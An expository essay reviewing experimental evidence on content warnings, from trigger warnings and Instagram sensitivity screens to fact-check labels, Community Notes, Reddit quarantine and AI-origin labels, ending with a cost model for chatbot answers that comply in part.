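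Kimble and colleagues then followed the students to see how long the distress lasted. On a scale from 0 to 10, it averaged between 5.1 and 5.6 right after the reading, depending on trauma history. It fell below 3 within a few days and to about 2 after two weeks. Students with probable PTSD were more distressed throughout, but their symptoms had not worsened two weeks later. Only 24 of them provided usable data for that comparison, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. If the harm is this brief, a warning can prevent only a little harm, and it would have to prevent a large share of that to justify any burden on readers.

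Laboratory volunteers are also not patients in treatment. In the meta-analysis, 142 of the 144 effect sizes came from samples that included trauma survivors, but this is weak reassurance because most people qualify as survivors under a broad definition. In the study by Kimble and colleagues, 87% of the students had experienced at least one event on a checklist of traumas, while 12% had probable PTSD. The results for people who are seriously ill come from far fewer participants, and some are discouraging. *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings* (Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis, 2024) cites research in which warnings increased anxiety about the material among people who met the clinical threshold for PTSD.

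It isn't even clear that more avoidance would help patients. According to the meta-analysis, avoiding reminders makes PTSD worse, and treatment encourages patients to confront them. This is a good argument against organising one's life around warnings, but it gives weak support to surprising people with photographs. In exposure therapy, a patient faces a reminder for a sustained period with a therapist's guidance. *A nervous wait* points out that glimpsing something horrible on Instagram provides neither sustained exposure nor guidance.

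Distress may also be the wrong outcome to measure for some of the people at greatest risk. For *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* (2026), Marchant, Lewis and colleagues surveyed 5,294 people, 95% of whom had a history of self-harm. About three quarters of those with a history said that content they had seen online had led them to harm themselves more severely. For them, a warning has to prevent self-harm, and none of the trigger-warning experiments pooled by Bridgland and colleagues was designed to measure whether it does.

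More than 90% of the people in this survey said they would be likely to click on a covered post. When asked about a warning that specifically mentioned self-harm, 35% said it would make them less likely to look and 37% said more likely. The average effect would be close to zero, although most respondents expected the warning to change what they did. The respondents were volunteers, mostly young women, and their stated intentions may not match their behaviour. But their answers show why an average effect of zero doesn't mean a warning is harmless. If the people it attracts are in more danger than those it deters, the warning does damage even though the total number of viewers stays the same.

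### What people expect from warnings

Warnings are still popular. In *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?*, 67% of young people and 55% of adults who had seen such content wanted platforms to put warnings before it. One explanation is that people overestimate what warnings do. To test this, Sevincer and colleagues asked German students what effects they expected, and analysed the answers of 198 who had not heard of the meta-analysis.

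| Expected effect of a warning | For themselves | For others | Pooled effect in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| More avoidance | 48% | 71% | 0.06, not reliably different from zero |
| Less distress from the material | 31% | 42% | None |
| More distress beforehand | 60% | 73% | 0.43 |
| Better comprehension | 44% | 47% | 0.06, not reliably different from zero |

The students were most clearly wrong about avoidance. Nearly half expected a warning to make them avoid material, and almost three quarters expected this of others, but only 15% of people in the Instagram experiment left a single image covered. The comparison is loose, because a student who expects to avoid some things may still look at most of them. Students also expected larger effects on other people than on themselves for every outcome except distress from the material, so some may support warnings for the sake of classmates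 they imagine to be more fragile.

The students predicted the effect on distress more accurately. About as many expected warnings to reduce their reaction to the material as to increase it, so their average answer was close to the experimental result of no effect. Most also correctly expected to feel worse between the warning and the material. Yet 83% said that lecturers should give warnings before upsetting material. This makes sense if students want warnings for some reason other than comfort, though Sevincer and colleagues call it perhaps paradoxical.

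One such reason is respect. A lecturer who gives a warning shows that they have thought about the people in the room, and a listener may value that without feeling any calmer. *A nervous wait* acknowledges that warnings may affect whether people feel respected, and an experiment described in PsyPost's *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response* measured this directly. In the cost model, the value of feeling respected gives the warning a negative net cost, so it can be worth giving even if it prevents no harm.

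Some warnings also serve purposes that measures of distress don't capture. Australian broadcasters, for example, warn viewers that a programme may contain images or names of people who have died. According to The Mental Elf, seeing these can violate strongly held cultural prohibitions for some Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, as well as cause distress. A viewer who switches off after the warning avoids breaking such a prohibition, whether or not the programme would have distressed her.

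Screens meant to respect viewers can harm the person in the picture. In the survey by Marchant and colleagues, 89% thought that covering a post or marking it with a warning could draw more attention to the person who posted it. About a fifth of respondents had experienced a post being covered or removed because it showed healed self-harm scars, and roughly nine in ten of those said this was harmful to them at the time. The question combined covering with removal, so the answers don't show how much harm covering alone does. Still, a platform that considers only how much a screen irritates viewers will overlook the harm to the people whose posts it covers.

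## What the label says: warning, description or instruction

An Instagram screen warns people that a picture may upset them but doesn't say what the picture shows. That is a choice of wording, and a platform could easily make a different one. On a news photograph of a bus crash, for instance, the cover could carry any of these invented labels:

| Type of label | Wording |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity warning | "Sensitive content. Some people may find this photo upsetting." |
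| Brief content description | "Photo of a bus crash with injured passengers" |
| Detailed content description | "A woman with a deep cut across her face sits beside an overturned bus, and a man lies bleeding under a seat" |
| Handling instruction | "If you look, remind yourself that rescuers came and the passengers got help" |

The brief description lets someone who can't bear road accidents skip the photo, and lets someone who only minds pictures of surgery look at it. The detailed description includes so much that reading it is a little like seeing the photo. The instruction is meant to make looking easier for people who are going to look anyway.

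### Two reasons to look

Psychologists have two main explanations for why a warning might attract people. One is *reactance*, or resistance to being told what to do, which may also draw teenagers to restricted games. The other is the *information gap*, in which people know that something is hidden but not what it is, so they look to find out. Victoria Bridgland, who led the diary study of trigger warnings, proposed both in comments quoted by The Independent. Bridgland said that warnings seem to create a forbidden-fruit effect and that, because they are often as short as "TW", they also leave people wondering what they are missing.

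The platform should remove the advice and state only the facts if the problem is reactance. If the problem is the information gap, it should add facts and can keep the advice.

Dolan reports that more than half of those who saw warnings in the diary study gave curiosity as their main motive for looking. This fits the information gap explanation, but people who looked out of defiance might also call it curiosity because that sounds better. Experiments that change either the advice or the facts are therefore more informative than asking people why they looked.

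### Removing the advice

In 1998 Brad Bushman suggested using information labels to make harmful products less attractive without provoking reactance. He tested the idea on television violence in 2006, with 900 people in five age groups, from 9 to 11 up to 21 and over. They read descriptions of violent and non-violent programmes and rated how much they wanted to watch each one. Each description had a warning label that gave advice, an information label that gave none, or no label. According to the abstract, reproduced in *Are warning labels a terrible idea?*, the warning labels, but not the information labels, drew people of all ages to the violent programmes.

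This favours reactance. All the participants had read about the programme and had some idea of its content, so a large information gap is unlikely to explain the warning's appeal. However, like Bushman's earlier work with Stack, the experiment measured only stated interest in programmes that people knew from a short text.

The information labels did not attract people, but they did not deter them either. If a warning has a label effect of −0.1 and an information label has an effect of zero, replacing the warning with the information label removes the harm the warning caused, but the new label still prevents nothing. It would be worth having only for people who like to be informed.

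The earlier film and game experiments are mixed evidence for reactance. The Surgeon General's warnings strongly attracted people, which fits reactance because advice from an authority should provoke more resistance. The pupils' reactions to real covers fit it badly, because age limits made almost no difference even though they are closer to a prohibition than content symbols are. Where violence symbols did attract children, they may have worked as an advertisement by showing what sort of game was in the box.

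Ofcom's trial of prompts on an imitation social network is a more indirect test of reactance, the tendency to resist being steered. Some prompts stressed how easy it was to change the content settings, and others were meant to give people a sense of control. If reactance were the main influence, the second kind should have worked better. But Ofcom reported that 17% of people who saw the second kind checked their settings, compared with 23% of those told that changing them was easy. This counts only slightly against reactance, because a prompt about settings may be too mild to provoke it.

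### Adding the facts

The first study of Instagram's warning screens found that most people would uncover the image. Flinders University's *Warning screens fail to deter Instagram users from seeing graphic content* (2023) quoted the researchers as saying that platforms might need other ways to flag such content. Simister (2024) later tested some alternatives in *Beyond the blur*, a doctoral thesis from the same university.

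Simister first asked people why they had uncovered images on an imitation Instagram. They rated statements such as "I was eager to learn what the image was", and a statistical analysis grouped their answers into a few underlying reasons. They endorsed seeking information most strongly. The other reasons involved positive and negative feelings and avoidance. Defiance did not emerge as a separate reason, although participants could endorse only the reasons that the statements mentioned.

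Simister then varied how much the screens revealed about the images. People uncovered images most often when the screen used Instagram's current format, which gives no information about the content, and least often when the screen described it. This is hard to explain by reactance, because both kinds of screen covered the picture and warned about it, so they should have provoked equal resistance.

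The information gap explains the result well, but so does deterrence. Someone who reads "bus crash with injured passengers" may no longer be curious about the picture, or may decide that they don't want to see injured passengers. An experiment could separate these explanations by putting described and undescribed covers on harmless pictures too. If descriptions work by satisfying curiosity, a label such as "a bowl of fruit" should also make people less likely to uncover a picture, whereas deterrence should reduce viewing only of the unpleasant ones.

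For a platform, the distinction matters less than the size of the reduction, which appears limited. In a later experiment, participants saw a single covered picture, with or without a brief description, and most uncovered it (*Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2024)). Descriptions seem to make people look less often without stopping most of them from looking at least once.

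Descriptions may also work by drawing attention to what people already know. In the Ofcom sign-up trial, showing examples of sensitive content led more people to choose the reduced feed. Participants later sorted eight descriptions of posts into sensitive and not sensitive. They got 5.87 right on average, and those who had seen the examples did no better than the others. Shakhina and colleagues suggest that the examples made people think about sensitive content when choosing, and perhaps made it seem more threatening, without teaching them anything new. But the test came after everyone had browsed the feed, and it asked for people's own view of what was sensitive, so it could have missed something they had learned about the platform's definition.

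Bushman's and Simister's results are compatible because their participants knew different amounts beforehand. Bushman's participants knew roughly what they would be watching, so the advice made the difference. Simister's saw a blurred picture, so the missing facts mattered more. A single experiment could test both explanations by showing each of four groups a cover with advice, facts, both or neither. Until someone runs it, a description without advice is the safest wording, since it does well under either explanation.

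Neither theory applies well to a chatbot user who asks how much kratom to take with Xanax. He knows what the answer contains because he asked for it, so the label "Contains amounts for combining kratom and Xanax" would only confirm that he had found what he wanted. Descriptions probably deter more people in a feed, which shows them content they didn't ask for, than in a chatbot or a search engine.

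### How much to describe

More detail in a description is not necessarily better. *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* found that people's anxiety rose more when they saw a screen with a detailed description than when they saw one with a brief description or none, and that it was similar in the last two cases. The single-picture experiment measured distress after people had looked at the picture, and found that a brief description made no difference to that either.

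So brief descriptions appear to reduce viewing without upsetting people, while detailed ones appear to upset even those who never uncover the content. This is plausible for a label like the third one in the table above, which makes readers picture the injured woman's face whether or not they click.

A German-led team found an advantage in detailed warnings. PsyPost reports that Hannah Willems and colleagues showed 143 healthy adults a 12-minute film with scenes of physical and sexual violence and a fatal car accident. One group first read a detailed warning that described the violence and mentioned possible reactions such as anxiety or intrusive memories (unwanted memories that come back on their own). A second group read only that the film might be distressing, and a third saw only a standard age restriction. All participants then kept a diary of intrusive memories for three days.

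Neither warning reduced anxiety before or after the film. But the group with the vague warning had significantly more intrusive memories than the group with the detailed one, and was less confident of coping with them. The group with only the age notice showed no such rise, so the vague warning seems to have been worse than none. Willems and colleagues suggest that it led people to expect a threat without knowing what it was. They may have watched more closely for danger, which would make the scenes come back more easily later.

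That would be a serious drawback, because platforms mostly use vague warnings. The evidence is still thin. With about 48 people in a group, an experiment is likely to detect only differences of more than half a standard deviation. Overall distress did not differ between the groups, and it is unclear how carefully people read the warnings. The detailed warning also differed from the vague one in two ways, since it described the film and told people how they might react. People who have read that intrusive memories are a normal response may worry less about the first one, and so have fewer. A longer description of the violence wouldn't provide that benefit.

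*How to Design a Trigger Warning* (Willems, Glombiewski and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract covering two studies, concludes that warnings help most when they specify the content and outline likely reactions. In the film experiment, though, the detailed warning's clear advantage was over the vague one, which supports rewriting existing warnings more than adding new ones.

The conflict with the Instagram experiments may be partly about what counts as "detailed". A warning that names the kinds of violence and the possible reactions might count as detailed before a film but brief on a photograph. The experiments also measured different things. The Instagram researchers recorded anxiety while people looked at the screens, and Willems and colleagues counted memories over the next three days. A label could increase the anxiety and still reduce the memories. A film also needs only one warning,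 whereas a feed may show many covers in a few minutes, so the unpleasantness of reading them adds up.

In an earlier American experiment, students read passages about physical and sexual assault, and the type of trigger warning made no difference to their distress, according to PsyPost's *Students with trauma are not more likely to be triggered* (2022). However, the passages caused little distress in any group, so there was little for a better warning to reduce.

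The cost model gives a rule for choosing between two wordings. Replacing one label with another is worthwhile if the extra harm it prevents exceeds the extra burden:

*pH*(*e*₂ − *e*₁) > *c*₂ − *c*₁.

For a brief description, the right-hand side is close to zero, so even a small gain in the label effect justifies including it. A detailed description needs a larger gain: with *p* = 0.12 and *H* = 10, a description that adds 0.05 to the burden must raise the label effect by about four percentage points.

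Specific wording also affects who views a post. People with experience of self-harm told Marchant and colleagues in interviews that a warning has to name self-harm or suicide to be effective, and one described scrolling past such posts to avoid a setback. But the divided answers in their survey suggest that these labels also help some people find the posts, so a platform should probably not rely on a description alone for this subject.

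Too much detail in a label on a chatbot's answer could defeat the label's purpose. A written description of the bus crash can't reproduce the photograph, but a detailed enough description of an answer about a drug would include the dose.

### Telling people how to look

Warnings and descriptions don't tell viewers how to cope with what they see. *Including cognitive emotion regulation instructions on sensitive-content screens reduces distress* (2025) tested screens that told people how to manage their emotions while they looked. One technique was distraction, or thinking about something unrelated, such as the layout of one's kitchen. The other was reappraisal, or thinking about the picture in a way that changes its emotional meaning. A viewer of the bus crash might concentrate on the rescue instead of the injuries.

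In the first of two studies, the researchers trained participants in distraction and reappraisal, then showed each of them negative images behind screens that told them to use one of the techniques or gave no instruction. Participants reported less distress after either instruction than after none. In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned people to get distraction instructions or no instructions, and those who got them again reported less distress.

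These results also suggest why ordinary warnings don't reduce distress. People evidently can reduce it themselves, but a warning alone doesn't prompt them to try.

It is unclear how well this would work on a real platform. Only trained participants tried reappraisal, and Instagram's users have had no training. People who have just read an instruction meant to make them feel better may also report feeling better because they think they should. This risk is greatest in the first study, where everyone saw all three kinds of screen and could compare them. Distraction also makes viewers take in less of the photograph, because they are busy picturing a kitchen. That hardly matters with an image somebody stumbled on, but it defeats the purpose of a news picture.

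An instruction also reduces harm by making a picture less upsetting to those who look, whereas a description reduces how many people look. Total distress depends on both. In the five-minute browsing experiment, people uncovered 71% of the covered images. If an instruction cut the distress of those who looked by a fifth (an invented figure), total distress would be 57% of what it would be if everyone looked without an instruction. A description would have to reduce the share who look from 71% to 57% to have the same effect. A platform can use both, with one line about the content and another about how to view it.

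Reactance could also make instructions backfire, since they tell people what to do. *Are warning labels a terrible idea?* cites a 2004 study in which people chose unhealthy foods more often after reading recommendations for healthier brands. An instruction on how to look at a picture may not provoke reactance because it leaves people free to decide whether to look. Instructions such as "Do not forward this" and "speak to a pharmacist first" do interfere with people's choices, and neither the screen experiments nor the film experiment tested anything like them.

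Bridgland doubts that better wording will help, and told Dolan in October 2025 that various recent attempts to improve trigger warnings had failed. The studies of emotion-regulation instructions are an exception if their results hold up outside the laboratory. Bridgland has turned to ways of helping people after they have seen something upsetting, which would also reach those who saw it without a warning.

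## Labels and restrictions on social platforms: belief, sharing and reach

Rewording sensitivity warnings has produced modest gains at best. *Fact-check labels*, which are notices that someone has checked a post and found it false or misleading, seem to do better.

*Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) reports the largest set of experiments on these labels. Across 21 experiments, 14,133 American participants saw true and false news posts, either without labels or with warnings on a high proportion of the false ones. In ten experiments participants rated the accuracy of the headlines, and in the other 11 they said whether they would share them. The warnings reduced belief in labeled false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by just under 25%, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online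 Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024).

These are relative reductions. If 30 in 100 people would share a false headline without a label, about 23 would share it with one. If harm is proportional to sharing, the label effect is about 0.25, about twice the 0.12 a label needed to break even in the earlier invented example.

The labels also worked on people who distrust fact-checkers, though less well, reducing belief by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%. Distrust cut the effect on belief by more than half but the effect on sharing by only about a third. Concern for reputation, one of the explanations Martel and Rand suggest, would explain the difference, since someone who thinks fact-checkers are biased may still not want friends to see them share a post marked false. But separate experiments measured belief and sharing, so the difference could have other causes.

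Martel and Rand noted in an earlier review, *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (2023), that how much labels help depends on how a platform implements them. In the 21 experiments, participants looked at one headline after another and answered a question about each, which makes a label hard to miss. Most of the false headlines also had labels, and no large platform labels nearly that large a share.

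### The posts without a label

The implied truth effect, in which warnings on some posts make the rest look more credible, depends on how readers interpret a missing label. A post may lack a label because nobody has checked it, or because someone checked it and found it true. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested for the effect in two experiments.

In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw six of the false headlines with the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election. People who saw no tags gave false headlines an average accuracy rating of 0.220 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tag lowered this to 0.187 for the headlines that carried it, while the untagged false headlines in the same group rose to 0.229. Both changes are small, perhaps because many people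 overlooked the tag or did not understand it. Facebook dropped the tag after its own studies found that it had little effect.

In the second experiment, 1,568 people who share political content online said which headlines they would consider sharing. Each person saw 16 true and 16 false headlines. One group saw no stamps, another saw a red "FALSE" stamp across the picture on 12 of the false headlines, and a third saw those stamps plus a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the true headlines.

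| Share of headlines people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, not stamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, not stamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

The "FALSE" stamps nearly halved sharing of the headlines that carried them but raised sharing of the other false headlines by about a fifth. The stamps cut sharing from 33.7% to 16.7% even for headlines that suited the participant's politics, whereas a forbidden-fruit effect would have increased it.

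Across all 16 false headlines, the stamps reduced sharing from 29.8% to 21.1%, because three quarters of those headlines were stamped. Sharing fell by 13.7 percentage points for stamped headlines and rose by 6.4 for unstamped ones, so the two effects cancel when about 32% of false headlines are stamped. If only a tenth were stamped and the effects stayed the same size, average sharing of false headlines would rise to 34.2%.

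The effects would probably not stay the same size. Participants knew that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, so a missing stamp was evidence that a headline was true. Of the 20 headlines without a "FALSE" stamp, 16 were true, which raised the chance from 50% to 80%. In MIT News' *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news*, Rand calls the readers' inference "perfectly rational". On a platform with equal numbers of true and false posts that labels a tenth of the false ones, a missing label raises the chance that a post is true only from 50% to about 53%. A reader who knew how little the platform had checked would have almost no reason to trust unlabelled posts more, so the danger comes from readers who assume that it checks most posts.

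Pennycook and colleagues propose labelling verified stories too, so that a missing label clearly means nobody has checked the story. In their experiment this removed the implied truth effect. The share of participants who thought unlabelled headlines had passed a fact-check fell from 38% to 16%. But participants also became less willing to share true headlines without a label (35.2%, compared with 40.9% when no headlines were labelled). An accurate report from a small local newspaper would therefore be shared less until someone verified it. Verifying true stories also takes up fact-checkers' time, when they already cannot keep up with the false ones.

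### Community Notes and the cost of delay

On X, formerly Twitter, users write fact-checks through a programme called Community Notes. Contributors propose notes on posts they consider misleading, and others rate the notes. X displays a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Because X publishes the notes and ratings, researchers can estimate the effects of fact-checks on a real platform.

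Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts on which someone had proposed a note in spring 2023. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. For each of these, they built a comparison from posts whose proposed notes never appeared, weighted to match the post's views, likes and reposts over time until its note appeared. Posts with notes then gained 46.1% fewer reposts than their comparisons, but only 11.6% fewer over their whole lifespan.

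*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) matched posts by their content and their authors' profiles, then compared how reposting changed once a note appeared. Using data on 237,677 posts over 20 months, the study estimated that notes reduced reposting by 62.0% after they appeared and by 15.3% over the first 36 hours of a post's life. Much of the gap between the two teams' estimates seems to come from the periods they studied, since Chuai and colleagues found that the effect grew from about 25% in the programme's first months to about 70% near the end of their data.

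Both sets of figures suggest that about three quarters of reposting was over by the time the note appeared. (Dividing 11.6 by 46.1, or 15.3 by 62.0, gives about a quarter still to come.) Slaughter and colleagues show how quickly the benefit disappears:

| Time from post to note | Fewer reposts after the note | Fewer reposts in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
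| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

In Chuai and colleagues' data, the median note took 18.1 hours to appear, while a typical post had collected half of its reposts within about six hours. They calculated that showing every note two hours after the post would have cut total reposts by 53.1%. A platform could therefore gain much more from faster notes than from more persuasive ones. At the current delay, even a note that stopped all further reposting would prevent only about a quarter of total reposts.

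The delay includes the time it takes to write a note, which *Request a Note* (2025) put at a median of 8.2 hours, and the time it then takes to collect ratings. Since July 2025 X has let outside developers run AI note writers, and a report cited in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) attributes half of all notes to eight AI bots. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that submissions grew 1.59-fold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. Together, these figures imply that the total number of ratings rose by only about 3%.

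According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never show one. In Slaughter and colleagues' sample, X displayed notes on 17% of posts. If those posts were as popular as the others, the notes prevented about 2% of reposts across the whole sample. Posts with notes tend to be more popular, which would raise this figure. Some of the posts without notes may not have been misleading.

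*The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that posts were less likely to get a note if people judged them harder to fact-check. Hard-to-check falsehoods may well be the ones readers most need help with, and an implied truth effect would make them even more credible. Slaughter and colleagues could not test for this effect because they had no data on how readers judged posts without notes.

A note also reduces a post's views much less than its likes and reposts. After the note appears, likes fall by 44.1%, about as much as reposts, while replies fall by 21.9% and views by 13.5%. Over the post's lifetime, views fall by 5.5%. If a false health claim does harm whenever someone reads it, the label effect is closer to 0.05 than to 0.12. This estimate assumes the note has no effect on people who read the post, so it is too low if the note also makes them doubt the claim.

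Notes probably do little to stop people who post falsehoods from posting more. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no detectable drop in these users' later misleading posts. However, Chuai and colleagues estimate that a displayed note doubles the odds that the author deletes the post.

### Warnings that require a click

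A Community Note appears next to the post, where a reader can overlook it. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (Kaiser, Wei et al., 2020) compared warnings beside the content with interstitial warnings, which cover the page until the reader chooses to continue or go back. The idea comes from web browsers, whose full-page malware warnings keep users away from dangerous sites about 75% to 90% of the time.

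In a laboratory study, 40 students used Google to look up facts such as the party of Taiwan's premier. Half saw two warnings beside search results, and the other half saw two interstitial warnings. Students opened the flagged site in 33 of 40 cases when the warning was beside the result, and in 18 of 40 when it was interstitial. In interviews, 13 of the 20 students who saw warnings beside results had not realised they had seen a disinformation warning.

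The researchers then tested eight interstitial warning designs on 238 online workers who used a simulated search engine. Participants continued past only 16% of the warnings. They visited a second source in 86% of searches with a warning and 19% of searches without one.

The warning's wording made no detectable difference to whether people visited another source. One design had a skull and the words "WARNING: This website is dangerous", and hardly anyone who saw it understood that the problem was false information. Another had text explaining that the site contained misleading or false information and suggesting that people look elsewhere. Among politically liberal participants, 85% visited another source after the skull and 87% after the explanation. Kaiser and colleagues acknowledge that people may have turned back because continuing was a nuisance, rather than because they had made an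 informed decision about the site.

On an imitation Instagram feed, by contrast, most people clicked to uncover a photograph hidden by a content screen. This may be because participants who turned back from one search result could easily find the fact they needed in another, whereas no other picture would satisfy someone curious about the covered one. If so, interstitial warnings should work less well on a reader who wants a particular article by a favourite commentator.

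For platforms, an interstitial (full-page) warning is stronger than a note and weaker than removal. *Warnings That Work* (Kaiser, Mayer and Matias, 2021) gives the example of a 2020 *New York Post* story that Twitter first stopped people from sharing because it appeared to come from hacked material. After accusations of censorship, Twitter switched to just labelling the story. An interstitial warning would have left it available while making sure readers knew about the doubts.

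#### What Facebook's 95% means

Facebook said that it labelled 50 million pieces of misinformation between March and May 2020, and that 95% of users did not click through the warning to see the content. Rand replied in Quartz that people click on very little in a Facebook feed anyway, so a 5% click rate is not necessarily a success.

Suppose that 1,000 people see a warning and 50 of them click. What the warning achieved depends on how many would have clicked without it:

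| Clicks without the warning | Clicks with it | Clicks prevented | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | −20 | −0.67 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 50 | 10 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 50 | 150 | 0.75 |

The 95% figure is consistent with a warning that prevents three quarters of clicks or one that increases clicks by two thirds. By the earlier break-even of 0.12, the warning is worthwhile only if the ordinary click rate is above about 5.7%, which is less than one percentage point above the rate at which the warning would have no effect.

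Rand's objection applies best to links, which people have to click whether or not there is a warning. When a photograph or short text is covered, as on Instagram, most people would have seen it without the cover, so if 95% left the cover in place, exposure may have fallen by nearly that much. Facebook's total combines these cases, and interpreting it would require separate figures for each.

#### Quarantine on Reddit

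Reddit's quarantine puts an interstitial warning in front of an entire community. Anyone who clicks through can still enter, so quarantine falls between leaving a community alone and banning it.

Quarantine avoids the delay that weakens Community Notes, because the warning covers each new post as soon as it goes up. It is also much less precise, since it covers a community's harmless posts too. It mostly affects newcomers, because regular members have already decided that they like the community, and one extra click is unlikely to change their minds.

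A warning that only deters newcomers can still shrink a community, though slowly. A hypothetical community of 1,000 members that gains 100 members and loses a tenth of its membership each year stays the same size. If a warning turns away half of the newcomers, membership falls to 950 after one year and eventually settles at 500, even if existing members don't change their behavior. A researcher would find no effect by measuring only what members posted in the first month and a large effect by measuring only new arrivals, though the second measure might miss people who had joined a similar community elsewhere.

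### Labels about where content came from

Many platforms now label images made with AI. An "AI-generated" label describes how an image was made, not whether it is misleading. For example, a chart drawn with AI may be accurate, while a false caption can make a genuine photograph misleading.

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed each of 7,579 Americans one post with a misleading, AI-generated image. In the first of two experiments, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for a "false" label and 0.27 for a "manipulated" label. The "AI-generated" label had almost no effect on whether people said they would share the post (0.04, not reliably different from zero), while the labels that did not mention AI all reduced intended sharing.

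In the second experiment, a label stating both that the image was AI-generated and that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. The "AI-generated" label alone again did not reliably reduce sharing. But every label had only a small effect on sharing, so the evidence that labels giving a verdict reduce sharing more than labels stating an image's origin comes mainly from the first experiment. The labels were small banners under the image, and some participants said they had not noticed them at first.

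A label about origin may not change whether people believe a written argument. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. The messages were persuasive, and attributing them to AI or to a human expert made no difference, although most participants believed the attribution. This makes sense if people judged the reasons on their merits. But a picture of an arrest is evidence only if a camera recorded it, so learning that a program made it removes most of its value as evidence.

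People may also read more into an origin label than it states. Wittenberg and colleagues cite research in which labelling news headlines as AI-generated made people less likely to believe and share them, even when the headlines were true, because readers assumed that AI had invented the whole story. A platform that labels all AI content would therefore reduce trust in accurate posts as well as false ones. If it labels only the AI images it detects, the undetected ones might seem more credible, as unlabelled headlines did in the implied truth experiments.

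#### Does it matter who gives the warning?

The evidence on whether a label's source matters is mixed. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes a 2020 study by Yaqub and colleagues in which labels from fact-checkers deterred people from sharing false stories more than labels from news media, the public or AI. It also notes that a generic label, such as Reddit's quarantine notice, leaves readers to assume that the platform is responsible.

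In the laboratory study of search warnings, eight of the 40 students said they would be more likely to heed a browser warning if they knew Google had triggered it. One student clicked through because he thought Princeton University had flagged the site and did not consider the university a credible judge of disinformation.

Community Notes may succeed where "the public" did poorly as a source because a note gives more than a bare verdict. It explains what is wrong with the particular post, often with a link to evidence. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) cites research showing that this tailoring makes people trust notes more than generic misinformation flags. Notes also seem to work despite political distrust. Slaughter and colleagues estimated that they reduced later reposts by 55.1% on right-leaning posts and 41.8% on left-leaning ones,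 although research suggests that Republicans are less likely to rate notes as helpful.

### Why a verdict moves people more than a sensitivity warning

Fact-check labels clearly reduce belief and sharing, whereas trigger warnings have no reliable effect on whether people avoid material. The most plausible explanation is that a fact-check can make content less valuable to people. They share news partly because they think it is true, so they have less reason to share a story labelled false. A warning that a photograph of a bus crash may be upsetting doesn't cast doubt on whether the photograph is real.

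The late Community Notes support this explanation. When a note appeared more than 47 hours after the post, subsequent views were 13.6% higher than in the comparison and replies 27.0% higher, while likes were 22.2% lower. These notes seem to have made people curious about old posts that few were still reading, but less willing to approve of them, so a verdict doesn't necessarily remove curiosity.

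The contrast also arises partly because studies of fact-check labels mostly measure belief and sharing, while studies of trigger warnings mostly measure avoidance and distress. The closest match to avoidance is exposure, and Community Notes reduced later views by only 13.5%. Some of that reduction presumably came from fewer people reposting the content rather than from readers choosing to look away. Sharing is also public, so people who repost a story marked false risk looking foolish, whereas uncovering a blurred photograph is private. A fairer comparison would put a "false" label or an "upsetting" label on the same posts and measure both viewing and sharing.

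If a warning's effect depends on the value of the content, a chatbot's warning should work best when it undermines the user's reason for wanting the answer. A user who has already accepted the risk of mixing kratom and Xanax has little reason to stop when told it is risky. A warning that the amounts in the answer are unreliable might do more, because he wants amounts he can trust.

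## AI answers that comply in part

*Partial compliance* is an answer that gives general information and leaves out the details that would enable harm. For example, a chatbot can give useful information about a dangerous drug mixture without giving the amounts. The labels described so far leave the content unchanged, so their effect depends on what people do after reading them. A partial answer can prevent harm even if the user ignores all advice, as long as they can't get the missing details elsewhere.

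### One question, three answers

Someone who asks a chatbot how thieves steal cars without the key may be worried about their own car or may want to steal one.

| Answer | What it contains | What the owner gets | What the thief gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A sentence declining to help | Nothing | Nothing |
| Partial compliance | Some thieves relay the signal from a key inside the house; a signal-blocking pouch and a steering lock help | Most of what he needs | The general idea, without equipment or steps |
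| Full answer with a warning | The same, plus equipment and procedure, after a notice that theft is a crime | Slightly more than he needs | Everything |

The partial answer works well here because the owner has to know what kind of attack to guard against, while the thief needs a procedure. It would serve a car-security engineer less well, since he needs the same details as the thief.

The cost model needs one change to cover such answers. A label costs every reader about the same, *c*, but a partial answer costs harmless users some of what they came for. Let *k* be the share of the benefit they lose, which is 0 for a full answer and 1 for a refusal, and let *e* again be the share of harm prevented. The expected cost of a partial answer is then

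*p*(1 − *e*)*H* + (1 − *p*)*kB*.

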